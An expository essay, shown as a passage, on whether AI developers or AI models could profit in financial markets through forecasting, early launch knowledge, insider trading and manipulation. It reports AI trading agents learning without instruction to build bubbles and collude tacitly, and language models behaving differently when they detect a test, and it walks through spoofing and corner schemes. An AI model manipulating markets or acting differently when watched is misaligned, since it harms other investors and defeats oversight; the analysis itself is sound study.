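These results are evidence against the idea that any capable language model can beat the market using public information. They are much weaker evidence about a developer's best internal model, which would be stronger, could read far more than headlines, and might look for neglected companies rather than 56 that every large fund already watches.

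Trading in real time removes the memory problem. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 32 automated methods, first in a back-test on 2025 data, then in simulated trading at live prices, and then with real money. The methods ranged from simple statistical programs to teams of language-model agents. The method that did best in the back-test gained 72% in a year when Bitcoin fell 8%, but in the simulated trading of summer 2026 it lost 9% while Bitcoin rose 30%. A method built on the language model Qwen lost 69% in the back-test and then gained 38% in the simulated trading.

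Yu and colleagues traded real money with the four methods that had done best in the simulation by late August. Over the next four weeks, only one made a profit, and none beat holding Bitcoin. Four weeks is too short to rank the methods, but their earlier success did not carry over.

An older public contest had similar results. In autumn 2025 the AI company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts with no human help. After about two and a half weeks, two had made a profit and the other four had lost roughly 30% or more. Much stronger models have since overtaken all six.

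### Advanced models against weaker ones

An informed trader needs somebody to lose to it, and increasingly that somebody may be another AI. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put language models into a simulated market that economists had earlier used with human volunteers. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 rounds. The asset pays a dividend of 3 a round and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05 = 60. But the market price depends on what the agents expect:

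price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 193 if everyone forecasts 200, so an agent that sticks to 60, the correct value, gets the price wrong when the others forecast 200. Agents earn up to 1,300 points a round for accurate forecasts.

The experimenters tested 15 models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 when it played against copies of itself. In a market with five agents running Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that chases rising prices, Gemini soon began to predict their forecasts and base its own on them. It earned an average of 535.5 points a round, while the Qwen agents earned 387.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini also stopped forecasting 60, but it adapted more cautiously and earned 320.1 points, while the Qwen agents in its markets earned 405.8.

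Both models had worked out the correct value of the asset, so Gemini's advantage came from modelling its opponents. That skill might help a developer whose internal model faces many copies of a public model it knows well. The developer could test its forecasts on that public model before trading. But agents in this experiment earned points for accuracy and did not trade, so one agent's points did not reduce another's. Saxena and colleagues therefore showed that a stronger model can sometimes out-forecast weaker ones, but did not measure how much money it could take from them. They also found that Gemini's strategy made price swings in its markets larger.

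### Whether developers trade for themselves

As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind trades securities with an unreleased model. Developers have hired many people from quantitative trading firms, but people with that training also make good AI researchers. Developers also sell their models to banks and hedge funds, but the customer keeps the trading profit.

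The clearest link between a fund and an AI developer is between High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares, and DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's backing. The two businesses could share staff, computers and ideas. But DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models, so other traders soon get them too, and High-Flyer was successful before DeepSeek existed. High-Flyer's returns are therefore poor evidence that owning a language model helps a fund. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by a former OpenAI researcher, invests based on its views about AI and does not develop models.

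The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. A private company does not have to announce that it trades, and Medallion's history shows how much a successful trader wants to keep its methods secret. A developer preparing to sell shares to the public would find it harder to hide a trading business that earned billions, because its prospectus would have to describe any activity that matters to investors. But a small trial, or a separate fund with the same owners, could easily escape notice.

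## Trading on information others do not yet have

A developer that can't forecast better than other traders may still know some news before they do. It chooses its launch dates and prices, and it has its models' test results weeks or months before the public. If a launch will push down other companies' shares, the developer can bet against those shares before announcing it.

### The cotton gin

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that inventors could profit by trading on early knowledge of how their inventions would change prices, a source of profit that economists had overlooked. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, in 1794. He then spent years and a lot of money trying, mostly without success, to stop people from copying it. But he was also the first to know that cotton was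 about to become much cheaper to process. This would affect the price of cotton, the value of cotton land and of enslaved people, the business of shippers and warehouses, and the rival wool trade. Whitney could have traded on these changes before anyone else expected them, and would have profited even if everyone copied the machine.

Hirshleifer used an imaginary economy that has only corn to show where such profits come from. Everyone has 100 units of corn today, plus a right to 200 units next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade these rights. A right to one unit after a good harvest costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a right to one unit after a bad harvest costs 0.5, so each person's total wealth is 200 units of today's corn.

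One person secretly learns that the harvest will be good, exchanges everything they own for about 667 good-harvest rights, and then announces the news. The price rises to 0.5, so the rights are worth 333 units. The informed person is 67% richer, but no extra corn has grown, so other people have lost what this person gained. If everyone had heard the news at the same time, prices would have changed and nobody would have gained.

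News is more useful when people can still use it to decide what to produce, such as which crops to plant. Hirshleifer noted that a speculator has a reason to publish the news after placing a bet, since the profit depends on the price moving. Jaffe and Rubinstein, in *The Value of Information in Impersonal and Personal Markets*, replied that spreading information somebody already has can benefit society even in an economy without production. A developer that trades and then releases its model would fit this pattern. The release may benefit millions of people, but the trading profit comes from whoever traded at the old price.

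Hirshleifer also explained why an inventor might earn little this way. Whitney may have had too little money to place large bets, and he would have found it hard to sell the information to richer people, because anyone can claim to have a valuable secret. He couldn't be sure that cotton prices would fall either, since many other things affect them. Today's AI developers have far more money than Whitney, but they still can't be sure how prices will react. The size of the reaction may depend little on how important the invention is. In Hirshleifer's example, a minor change in locomotives leads a railway to choose a different route, which transforms land values along both routes.

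### The sell-offs of early 2026

Investors reacted this way to a small Anthropic product. Around the start of February 2026, the company released plug-ins that adapted its office assistant, Claude Cowork, for work such as law, sales and marketing. Software shares fell sharply. *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (Semafor, 2026) reported that some of the largest falls were at companies with big analytics businesses, such as Thomson Reuters, which owns a legal database. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and promoted its skill at financial research. Shares in the financial data company FactSet fell 10%, according to *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026).

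IBM's shares fell about 13% on 23 February, after Anthropic published an article about using its coding tool to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM mainframes. In late March, investors sold cybersecurity shares after a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos. Software shares fell again after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for about a month before the leak, so they had plenty of time to trade before other investors learned of it.

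Suppose a developer knows that its launch will make the share from the earlier example of price impact fall 10%. That share moves 2% on a typical day and has $500 million of daily trading. If the developer sells $50 million worth short, or a tenth of a day's trading, price impact costs it about 0.6% by the same rule of thumb, which leaves a profit of $4.7 million. In the earlier example, a correct forecast of a 0.3% rise earned only $5,000.

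That calculation assumes the developer knows how investors will react. Nolan reported that Anthropic had described the plug-ins as a fairly minor update, so the company may have been as surprised as everyone else. If only one launch in four causes the 10% fall and the others have no effect, the expected profit drops to about $930,000.

Even a trader who knew exactly how the market would react would earn about $94 million by betting against twenty such companies. Building up the position over several weeks could earn a few times more. Anthropic's estimated revenue from selling AI was about $44 billion a year, so the company would gain relatively little by betting against businesses that might be its customers, but the same profit would be enormous for one employee.

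Some of the fallen shares soon recovered part of their losses. On 24 February Anthropic presented several data and software companies as partners, and Thomson Reuters' shares rose sharply. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measured returns and trading volume for 31 companies over the three trading days around that event. Eight were vendors that service old computer systems, and their returns averaged close to zero. Trading in their shares was about twice its normal level, as was trading in seven software and infrastructure companies used for comparison. Someone who knew about the event in advance could have expected heavy trading without knowing whether to buy or sell.

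It is also hard to tell how much of each fall was due to Anthropic. OpenAI released a new coding model on the same day as Opus 4.6, and investors were already worried about software companies. Many analysts thought investors were overreacting. Share prices over a few days don't show whether the affected companies lost customers.

### Event studies of AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) is an event study of US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. An event study looks at how prices move around many similar events, so that unrelated news on any one date matters less. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying at the current price, and it falls when the price rises.

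Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. Yields also seemed to start falling before the release dates. This did not surprise Andrews and Farboodi, because developers had shown some models to outside experts in advance.

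A 0.1-point fall in yields raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years by about 1%. The government bond market is so liquid that a developer could trade far more there than in FactSet's shares. A bet of $1 billion would earn about $10 million on average. But yields move for many other reasons. If they typically move 0.06 points a day, random changes over 30 trading days have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, and a bet on a 0.1-point fall would win only about 62% of the time.

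The developer could also misjudge which way yields will move. In standard economic models, people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Both beliefs should push yields up. A developer that correctly saw its new model as a big step towards transformative AI and followed this theory would have bet on rising yields and typically lost money.

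Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the analysis to 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, over windows from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release but rose by about the same amount around the median open one. The two effects roughly cancelled out when he pooled all releases. He found no meaningful difference by model quality or by change in the Metaculus forecasts, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result for good and bad news.

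Perhaps investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. Or perhaps other events moved yields around these dates, since both studies assume that developers choose release dates independently of other news that affects bonds. Björkergren also shows that launch dates leak, citing a prediction market on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 that began to move four days before the launch.

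In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski estimated how closely each company's share price had followed growth in AI use. They measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models and handles about 2% of the world's AI traffic. They then compared the companies whose shares had followed this growth most closely with those whose shares had followed it least.

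Across 29 releases by leading developers, the first group outperformed the second by 1.73% from the release day to five trading days later. Adjusting for well-known investment styles reduced the gap to 0.93%, which was only weakly significant. Responses to 36 other releases were smaller. A developer that bought $100 million of the first group and shorted $100 million of the second would have made roughly $1–2 million per release before trading costs. But it would know in advance only about its own launches, which were a fraction of the 29.

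Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can also see how fast demand for their own models is growing, days or months before they report any sales. Borri and colleagues only approximated this information. Their study measured which companies' shares did better during an AI boom, but it did not test whether early knowledge of AI use predicts share prices.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese releases show how much the market's reaction depends on the details of a launch. DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were both open-weight models that performed close to the best closed models of their time. Marco Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared what happened to share prices:

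| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Period measured | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
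| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model, and DeepSeek's reported training costs were also very low. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips, so they sold Nvidia. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens, which was not unusually cheap for its quality. It mainly threatened other Chinese developers selling similar models. Shares in Zhipu, which had made the best open-weight model until then, fell the most.

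A trader who knew only the test scores would therefore not have known which shares to sell. Moonshot's staff also knew their model's price and which rival it would overtake, so they were better placed to predict Zhipu's fall than Anthropic's staff were to predict IBM's.

These figures do not isolate the effect of either release. Both periods were in earnings season, when many companies report their results. In July 2026, investors were also selling chip shares for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga therefore warns against treating the falls as even an upper limit on the releases' effect.

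The fear behind the first fall proved wrong, at least over the next eighteen months. Cheaper models led people to use more AI, and demand for AI chips did not decline. Nvidia's shares reached new highs later in 2025, so someone who had bet against the company before the fall would have needed to take the profit quickly.

### Did DeepSeek's owner trade on R1?

DeepSeek's ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer led some people to suspect that the fund had bet against Nvidia. The American investor Bill Ackman publicly wondered whether the fund had made a fortune. If $30 billion of Nvidia shares trade in a day, a fund that shorted 1% of that amount before the stock fell 17% would have made about $50 million.

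No public evidence shows that High-Flyer did this. The suspicion arises because it had a motive and knew about the model. High-Flyer mostly trades Chinese shares, though it could have placed such a bet through an intermediary.

The bet also would not have needed secret information. DeepSeek had published the roughly $5.6 million training cost of R1's base model in December 2024, and anyone could download R1 from 20 January. Nvidia's shares fell a week later, after people had tried the model and written about it. Any fund that understood the published papers could have placed the bet in the meantime. DeepSeek's staff had an advantage even after the release because they understood what they had made.

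### Bets by AI company staff

The confirmed misuse of AI launch information was by an employee, not an AI company. In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed someone for using its confidential information to bet on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a product launching by a given date. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets, so the amount of money involved is not public.

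The financial data company Unusual Whales had looked for similar bets on Polymarket, a prediction market that makes transactions public but doesn't name the traders. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, or accounts, as suspicious, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Some were bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reported that another new wallet made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive in November 2023.

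Unusual Whales chose these positions by criteria such as the age of the account, its past trades and the size of the bet, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. An outsider who opens an account to bet on a rumour can look the same as an employee, so some of the 77 positions may have been innocent. The search could also have missed employees who used old accounts or tipped off a friend.

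The sums are tiny compared with those in share trading. The 13 wallets staked about $24,000 each, and few people will take the other side of a large bet on the launch date of a web browser. An employee who wanted to make millions would do better to trade the shares of an affected company, and the trade would also be harder to notice among thousands of others.

### Stolen announcements

A developer with a lead in hacking could in theory steal other companies' news instead of waiting for its own. Criminals have done this without advanced AI. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers took about 150,000 unpublished press releases from companies that distribute them to the media, according to American prosecutors. Traders working with the hackers bought or sold shares before the news came out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put their profits at more than $100 million.

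In a later case, the Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin and his associates traded on stolen company results and made about $90 million. An American court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2023.

These cases suggest roughly how much stolen news is worth. Profits of $100 million over five years are large for a small gang but trivial for a large AI developer. The economists Akey, Grégoire and Martineau found that, in the press-release case, the traders' orders moved prices towards the coming news before it was public. Dealers also offered worse prices when these traders were active, as Kyle's model predicts. An AI system might steal more news at once, but its orders would still move prices and lead dealers to offer worse ones, and more trades would leave more evidence. The traders in both cases had repeatedly bet just before announcements, a pattern that investigators could compare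 with records of the break-ins.

### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the largest bets on AI of anyone who used to work at a leading developer. OpenAI fired him after about a year, Fortune (2026) reported. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. That year he also started a hedge fund of the same name, whose backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. By October 2025 the fund managed over $1.5 billion, according to a Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner (Goldman, 2025).

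The fund bought shares in companies that make memory chips or run data centres, and a stake in Anthropic. It reportedly gained 439% in the first half of 2026. Reports of its size before the crisis range from over $20 billion to $45 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own.

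In July 2026 investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Some memory-chip shares fell about 30%, and chip shares as a whole had their worst month since 2002. Banks demanded more collateral from the fund, which sold shares to raise the cash and pushed prices down further. Other traders had worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to sell more. Aschenbrenner tried to sell part of the Anthropic stake, worth $3.5 billion, but the deal fell through.

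On 30 July the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public shares for more than 10% below market value. Aschenbrenner used the money to repay the fund's lenders. In a letter to investors, he compared the events to a bank run and wrote "We let you down this month", according to Reuters (Sen and Saini, 2026).

The fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. An investment of $100 at the start of 2026 would have been worth about $539 at the end of June and about $180 a month later. The fund still held roughly $10 billion, including the Anthropic stake.

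The trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. Its stake in the fund caused only part of the loss, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). The firm had also made bad bets on Asian shares, and the fund's troubles had pulled down prices across the market. Even so, Jane Street had made more than $40 billion in net trading revenue so far that year.

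Nothing in the public record shows that the fund Situational Awareness used secret information. Aschenbrenner had published his main argument before he started the fund, and anyone could have bought the same chip shares. In August the SEC demanded records concerning the fund's trading from four banks. *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026) names them as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) points out that an SEC inquiry does not imply that anyone broke the law. The fund said it would cooperate.

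### How debt can ruin a correct bet

The market recovered soon after the sale to Citadel, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The fund had already sold most of its shares, so it missed most of the recovery.

Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its own and borrows $3 billion to buy $4 billion of shares. If the shares fall 15%, they are worth $3.4 billion. The fund still owes $3 billion, so it has only $400 million of its own money left, and its debt is 7.5 times that amount. To get back to $3 of debt for every $1 of its own, it has to sell $1.8 billion of shares and use the money to cut its debt to $1.2 billion. If prices then return to where they started, the remaining shares are worth about $1.88 billion. The fund has lost 32% of its money, while an investor who bought the same shares without borrowing and held them would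 have lost nothing.

The fund does much worse if it has to sell everything at once. If it sells at 10% below the market price, it gets $3.06 billion and has $60 million left after repaying the $3 billion. It gains nothing if the price later recovers, because it no longer owns the shares.

A developer with secret knowledge of AI progress could fail in the same way. It might know a stronger model was coming and still run out of money if prices fell before the launch. Large positions are also hard to hide, and once other traders know someone may have to sell, they can profit by pushing prices down further.

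Aschenbrenner told investors in July that he had removed all the debt. By November he was talking to banks about borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). The fund was up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, but AI shares fell again in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). It is therefore still unclear whether his view of AI companies is right.

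### What insider-trading law allows

American law does not require everyone in a market to have the same information. The SEC's main rule on insider trading, Rule 10b-5, prohibits fraud in buying or selling securities such as shares and bonds. Trading on a secret is fraud only if it breaches a duty to someone. A company's managers owe such a duty to its shareholders, so they may not use its secrets to trade its shares. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court confirmed that secretly trading on confidential information is also fraud if it breaches a duty to whoever provided the information.

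The same launch plan can therefore be lawful for one trader to use and unlawful for another:

| Who trades | What they know | Usual position in American law |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, in another company's shares | Its own launch plans | Lawful |
| A developer, in its own shares | Its own launch plans, if they matter to investors | Unlawful until it publishes them |
| An employee, in any affected company's shares | The employer's secret launch plans | Unlawful if it breaches a duty to the employer |
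| A developer, in a customer's shares | Secrets that the customer shared in confidence | Unlawful |

A developer that bets against FactSet because of its own coming launch owes no duty to FactSet's shareholders and is using its own information, so the law generally allows the trade that Hirshleifer described. The legal position would be different if the developer had learned from FactSet's confidential files that the company was losing customers. This distinction matters a great deal because developers process large amounts of such material for business customers.

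*SEC v. Panuwat* shows that an employee's duty not to trade on confidential information can cover other companies' securities. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, who worked for the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on shares in Incyte, a similar company that had no part in the deal. Incyte's shares rose when the deal became public, and he made about $107,000. Medivation's policy barred staff from using its confidential information to trade other companies' securities. In 2024 a jury found Panuwat liable, and the court ordered him to pay a penalty of three times his profit. He appealed.

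An Anthropic employee who bet against FactSet before the release of Opus 4.6 would have been in a similar position. The SEC would have had to show that the launch plans were material to FactSet's investors. The 10% fall in FactSet's share price would have been useful evidence, though the employee could have replied that nobody had expected it.

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees then held about $232 billion of its equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each. Staff who know an unreleased model's test results may have to wait before they sell. Listed companies usually handle this by limiting trades to fixed periods or scheduling sales long in advance.

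EU and British rules are stricter than US rules in one respect: they can prohibit trading on inside information even if the trader has breached no duty. Inside information must be precise, unpublished and likely to affect a price significantly, but it can relate to a company indirectly. Plans for a launch that would hurt a European legal publisher could fit that definition, so a developer that bet against the publisher would take a bigger legal risk in Amsterdam or London than in New York.

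The law also covers prediction markets. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates exchanges such as Kalshi, and its Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud in much the same terms as the SEC's rule. An OpenAI employee who bets on a launch date in breach of a duty to OpenAI can therefore break the law. Kalshi also has its own ban on insider trading. Fortune (2026) reported that a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, and that Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years.

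These rules are harder to enforce on markets whose customers are anonymous. In 2025 Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, described insiders' bets as useful because they reveal information to everyone else. Insiders who bet this way make news public, as Hirshleifer's speculator does, but the people who took the other side of the bet lose money.

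## Moving prices through trades and coordinated algorithms

A trader who buys on early news pushes the price towards the asset's new value, while a manipulator pushes it away from that value or leads other people to misread the price. *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) divides manipulation into action-based, information-based and trade-based schemes.

In an action-based scheme, the manipulator changes what an asset is worth or seems to be worth. In 1901 the managers of American Steel and Wire sold the company's shares short and then closed its mills. The shares fell from about $60 to $40, and the managers bought them back and reopened the mills. An AI developer could similarly short a customer's shares and then cut off the customer's access to a model it depends on. Information-based schemes use false statements or rumours, such as the invented reports of empty shops in the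 earlier example. In a trade-based scheme, the manipulator only buys and sells.

### When buying and selling can pay

The round trip in the earlier order book lost money because nobody had raised their offers to buy. Suppose instead that buying 1,000 shares raises a stock's price from $100 to $101, and selling them lowers it back to $100. The trader buys and sells at the same average price, $100.50, and loses only the fees.

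The trader can profit if selling moves the price less than buying does. *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991) explains why this might happen. People who need cash often have to sell immediately, while people with money to invest can choose when to buy and tend to buy at the same times as each other. At other times, a large purchase is more likely than a large sale to come from someone with private information, so it moves the price more. If selling 1,000 shares lowered the price by only 50 cents, the trader above would sell at an average of $100.75 and make $250. This would be hard to repeat, because dealers who noticed the pattern would adjust their prices.

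Allen and Gale showed that a trader with no information can also profit by bluffing, even if all investors are rational, as long as they think the trader might be informed. Suppose a share is worth $100, and some large buyers know of a takeover that will make it worth $110. If investors believe that four out of five large buyers are informed, they will pay about $108 after they notice one. A bluffer might buy at an average of $104 while the price rises and sell at an average of $106 while it falls. Bluffing works only while it is fairly rare, because if investors thought that only one large buyer in five was informed, the price would reach just $102 and the bluff would fail.

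A developer known for excellent forecasts could bluff more convincingly than most traders. But order books don't usually name traders, so other investors would have to guess which orders were the developer's, and a few exposed bluffs would ruin its reputation.

### Corners and spoofing

A corner relies on people who are forced to buy. In a futures contract, the seller promises to deliver a commodity on a fixed date at a fixed price. Many sellers of silver futures own no silver and plan to buy their contracts back before that date. If one trader holds most of the contracts and most of the silver available for delivery, the sellers have to pay whatever that trader asks. The trader then has a huge amount of silver to sell, and selling it lowers the price.

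The Texan oil heirs Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt bought silver throughout the 1970s, saying they wanted protection against inflation. Silver rose from about $9 an ounce in mid-1979 to about $50 in January 1980. By then the brothers and their partners reportedly controlled well over 100 million ounces, including futures. That month the New York exchange limited how many contracts anyone could hold, then banned new purchases except to close out earlier bets. High prices also increased the supply of silver, as households sold cutlery to be melted down.

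On 27 March the price of silver fell below $11 an ounce. A holding of 100 million ounces, worth $5 billion at the peak, was now worth about $1.1 billion. The Hunts had borrowed heavily and could not meet their brokers' demands for cash, so a group of banks lent them $1.1 billion to prevent a wider crisis. In 1988 a jury found that they had conspired to manipulate the market, and both brothers went bankrupt.

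Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. In the earlier order book, the highest bid was $99.90 and the lowest offer was $100.10. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply bids $99.90 for 200 shares, then offers 5,000 shares at a price slightly above the highest bid. Other traders see the large offer, expect the price to fall, and sell 200 shares to the spoofer at $99.90. The spoofer cancels the large offer, then places a large buy order to help sell the 200 shares at $100.10. The cycle earns $40 and can take less than a second.

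The American trader Michael Coscia had a programmer write software to spoof futures markets. He made about $1.4 million in roughly three months of 2011. On one exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones, because he cancelled the large ones so quickly. In 2015 a jury convicted him in the first American criminal trial for spoofing, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

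### Jane Street's trades in India

A trader can also deliberately lose money on shares to gain more on a larger bet elsewhere. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, accused Jane Street in July 2025 of doing this to profit from options on Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares.

According to SEBI, Jane Street bought about $525 million of bank shares and futures on the morning of 17 January 2024, which pushed the bank index up. It also built an options position about seven times as large that would gain if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. Jane Street lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $88 million on the options. SEBI calculated that trading in the options that day was 353 times as large as trading in the bank shares, so purchases that moved the index also changed the value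 of bets in a much larger options market.

SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and impounded 48 billion rupees (about $565 million), which it considered unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm also had to close its open derivatives positions within three months or by expiry, whichever came first. Jane Street disputed the findings the next day, according to FOW (2025), a trade publication.

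The firm says this was arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. It says the banks were priced higher in the options market than in the share market, so it bought shares and bet against the index in options, which brought the two prices together. SEBI replied that an arbitrageur's two positions should be about the same size. The mismatch in size between the firm's positions is the strongest evidence against it, though a trader can combine an arbitrage with a lawful bet that the index will fall.

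SEBI let Jane Street trade again later in July, after the firm put the disputed money into escrow. Jane Street appealed to a tribunal for access to the investigation's records. It argued that earlier inquiries by the National Stock Exchange and a SEBI department had found no manipulation, according to Outlook Business' *Market Probe Escalates*. Outlook Business' *Sebi Opposes Jane Street’s Demand for More Trading Data* reported that SEBI planned to call the request a delaying tactic. In February 2026 the tribunal adjourned a hearing, according to Business Today's *Jane Street vs Sebi* (2026). It had not yet decided whether the trades were manipulation.

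Jane Street drew attention to its secret and very profitable Indian options strategy in April 2024, when it sued a rival, Millennium, for hiring away traders who knew about it. The publicity attracted SEBI's interest, according to *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades*.

These cases depended on different resources. The Hunts needed billions of dollars, and lost because the exchange could change its rules faster than they could sell. Coscia needed very little money but had to be faster than the traders he deceived. Jane Street had enough capital to move bank shares for a few hours and could profit in the much larger options market. An advanced AI system could search thousands of markets for similar pairs, where moving prices in one allows a larger profit in another, and it could learn how other trading programs react to a large order. It could not create such pairs, and the exchange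 would keep a record of every order.

### Algorithms that build bubbles together

In a simulated market, trading algorithms have learned to manipulate prices without instructions to do so. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji describe the experiment in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025). A few informed speculators, each big enough to move the price, trade with two other groups. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs bet against prices that are too high or too low, but trading constraints stop them from correcting every error.

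Suppose two such speculators learn that a $100 share is really worth $104, and suppose each million shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they buy 4 million shares, they pay $102 on average, the price reaches $104, and they make $8 million between them. If they buy 8 million instead, they pay $104 on average and push the price to $108. If positive-feedback investors respond to the rise by buying all 8 million shares at $108, the speculators make $32 million, and the feedback investors overpay by the same amount.

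Well-funded arbitrageurs would spoil this plan by short selling at $108 until the price fell to $104. But short sellers can run out of money before a bubble bursts.

The speculators also have to trust each other. Once the price reaches $108, each would like to sell before the other, so a plan both accepted at the start may no longer suit either of them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. One speculator could also leave the initial buying to the other. No large bubble would then form, and without one the other speculator could do little to punish the one that held back.

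The experimenters trained the speculators by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn the most. They also gave the speculators a planning module to predict how current trades would affect later opportunities. The speculators overcame both problems without communicating, by using price-trigger rules, under which a speculator changes its behaviour if the price leaves the expected range. When feedback trading was strong, they learned to create bubbles and sell out of them together. They also created negative bubbles, in which they pushed a price too low and profited from its recovery.

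*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) compares trading programs that plan ahead with simpler ones that only react to past results. After good news, the planning programs pushed the price well above the new value and then let it down gradually. The simpler programs did not do this.

Goldstein argues that such experiments are more reliable than experiments on people, because an algorithm can't detect whether it is in a laboratory or a real market. This is plausible for the simple programs he tested, but not for all advanced language models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites experiments in which some language models changed their behaviour when they detected signs of a test. Another limitation is that the other simulated traders follow rules the researchers chose. Real feedback investors might stop buying after a few losses,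 and real arbitrageurs might raise more money.

AI traders could themselves become the feedback investors. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), researchers gave every AI agent in a simulated market the same extra instructions. Bubbles grew when the instructions encouraged trend-following and shrank when they told agents to focus on an asset's underlying value. The small Qwen model in Saxena and colleagues' forecasting experiment chased rising prices even without such instructions.

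A developer whose public model did much of the world's trading could in principle train it to chase prices, though this would cheat the developer's own customers. The developer would have less influence if customers wrote their own instructions and used models from several developers.

### Algorithms that avoid competing

In tacit collusion, several parties keep prices or trades at profitable levels without any agreement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether informed traders' algorithms would learn to do this in a market based on Kyle's model, where colluding traders profit by moving the price less than their information warrants.

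Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and each million shares they buy raises the price by $1:

| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price rise | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 million | 3.33 million | $6.67 | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |
| Both hold back | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | $5.00 | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
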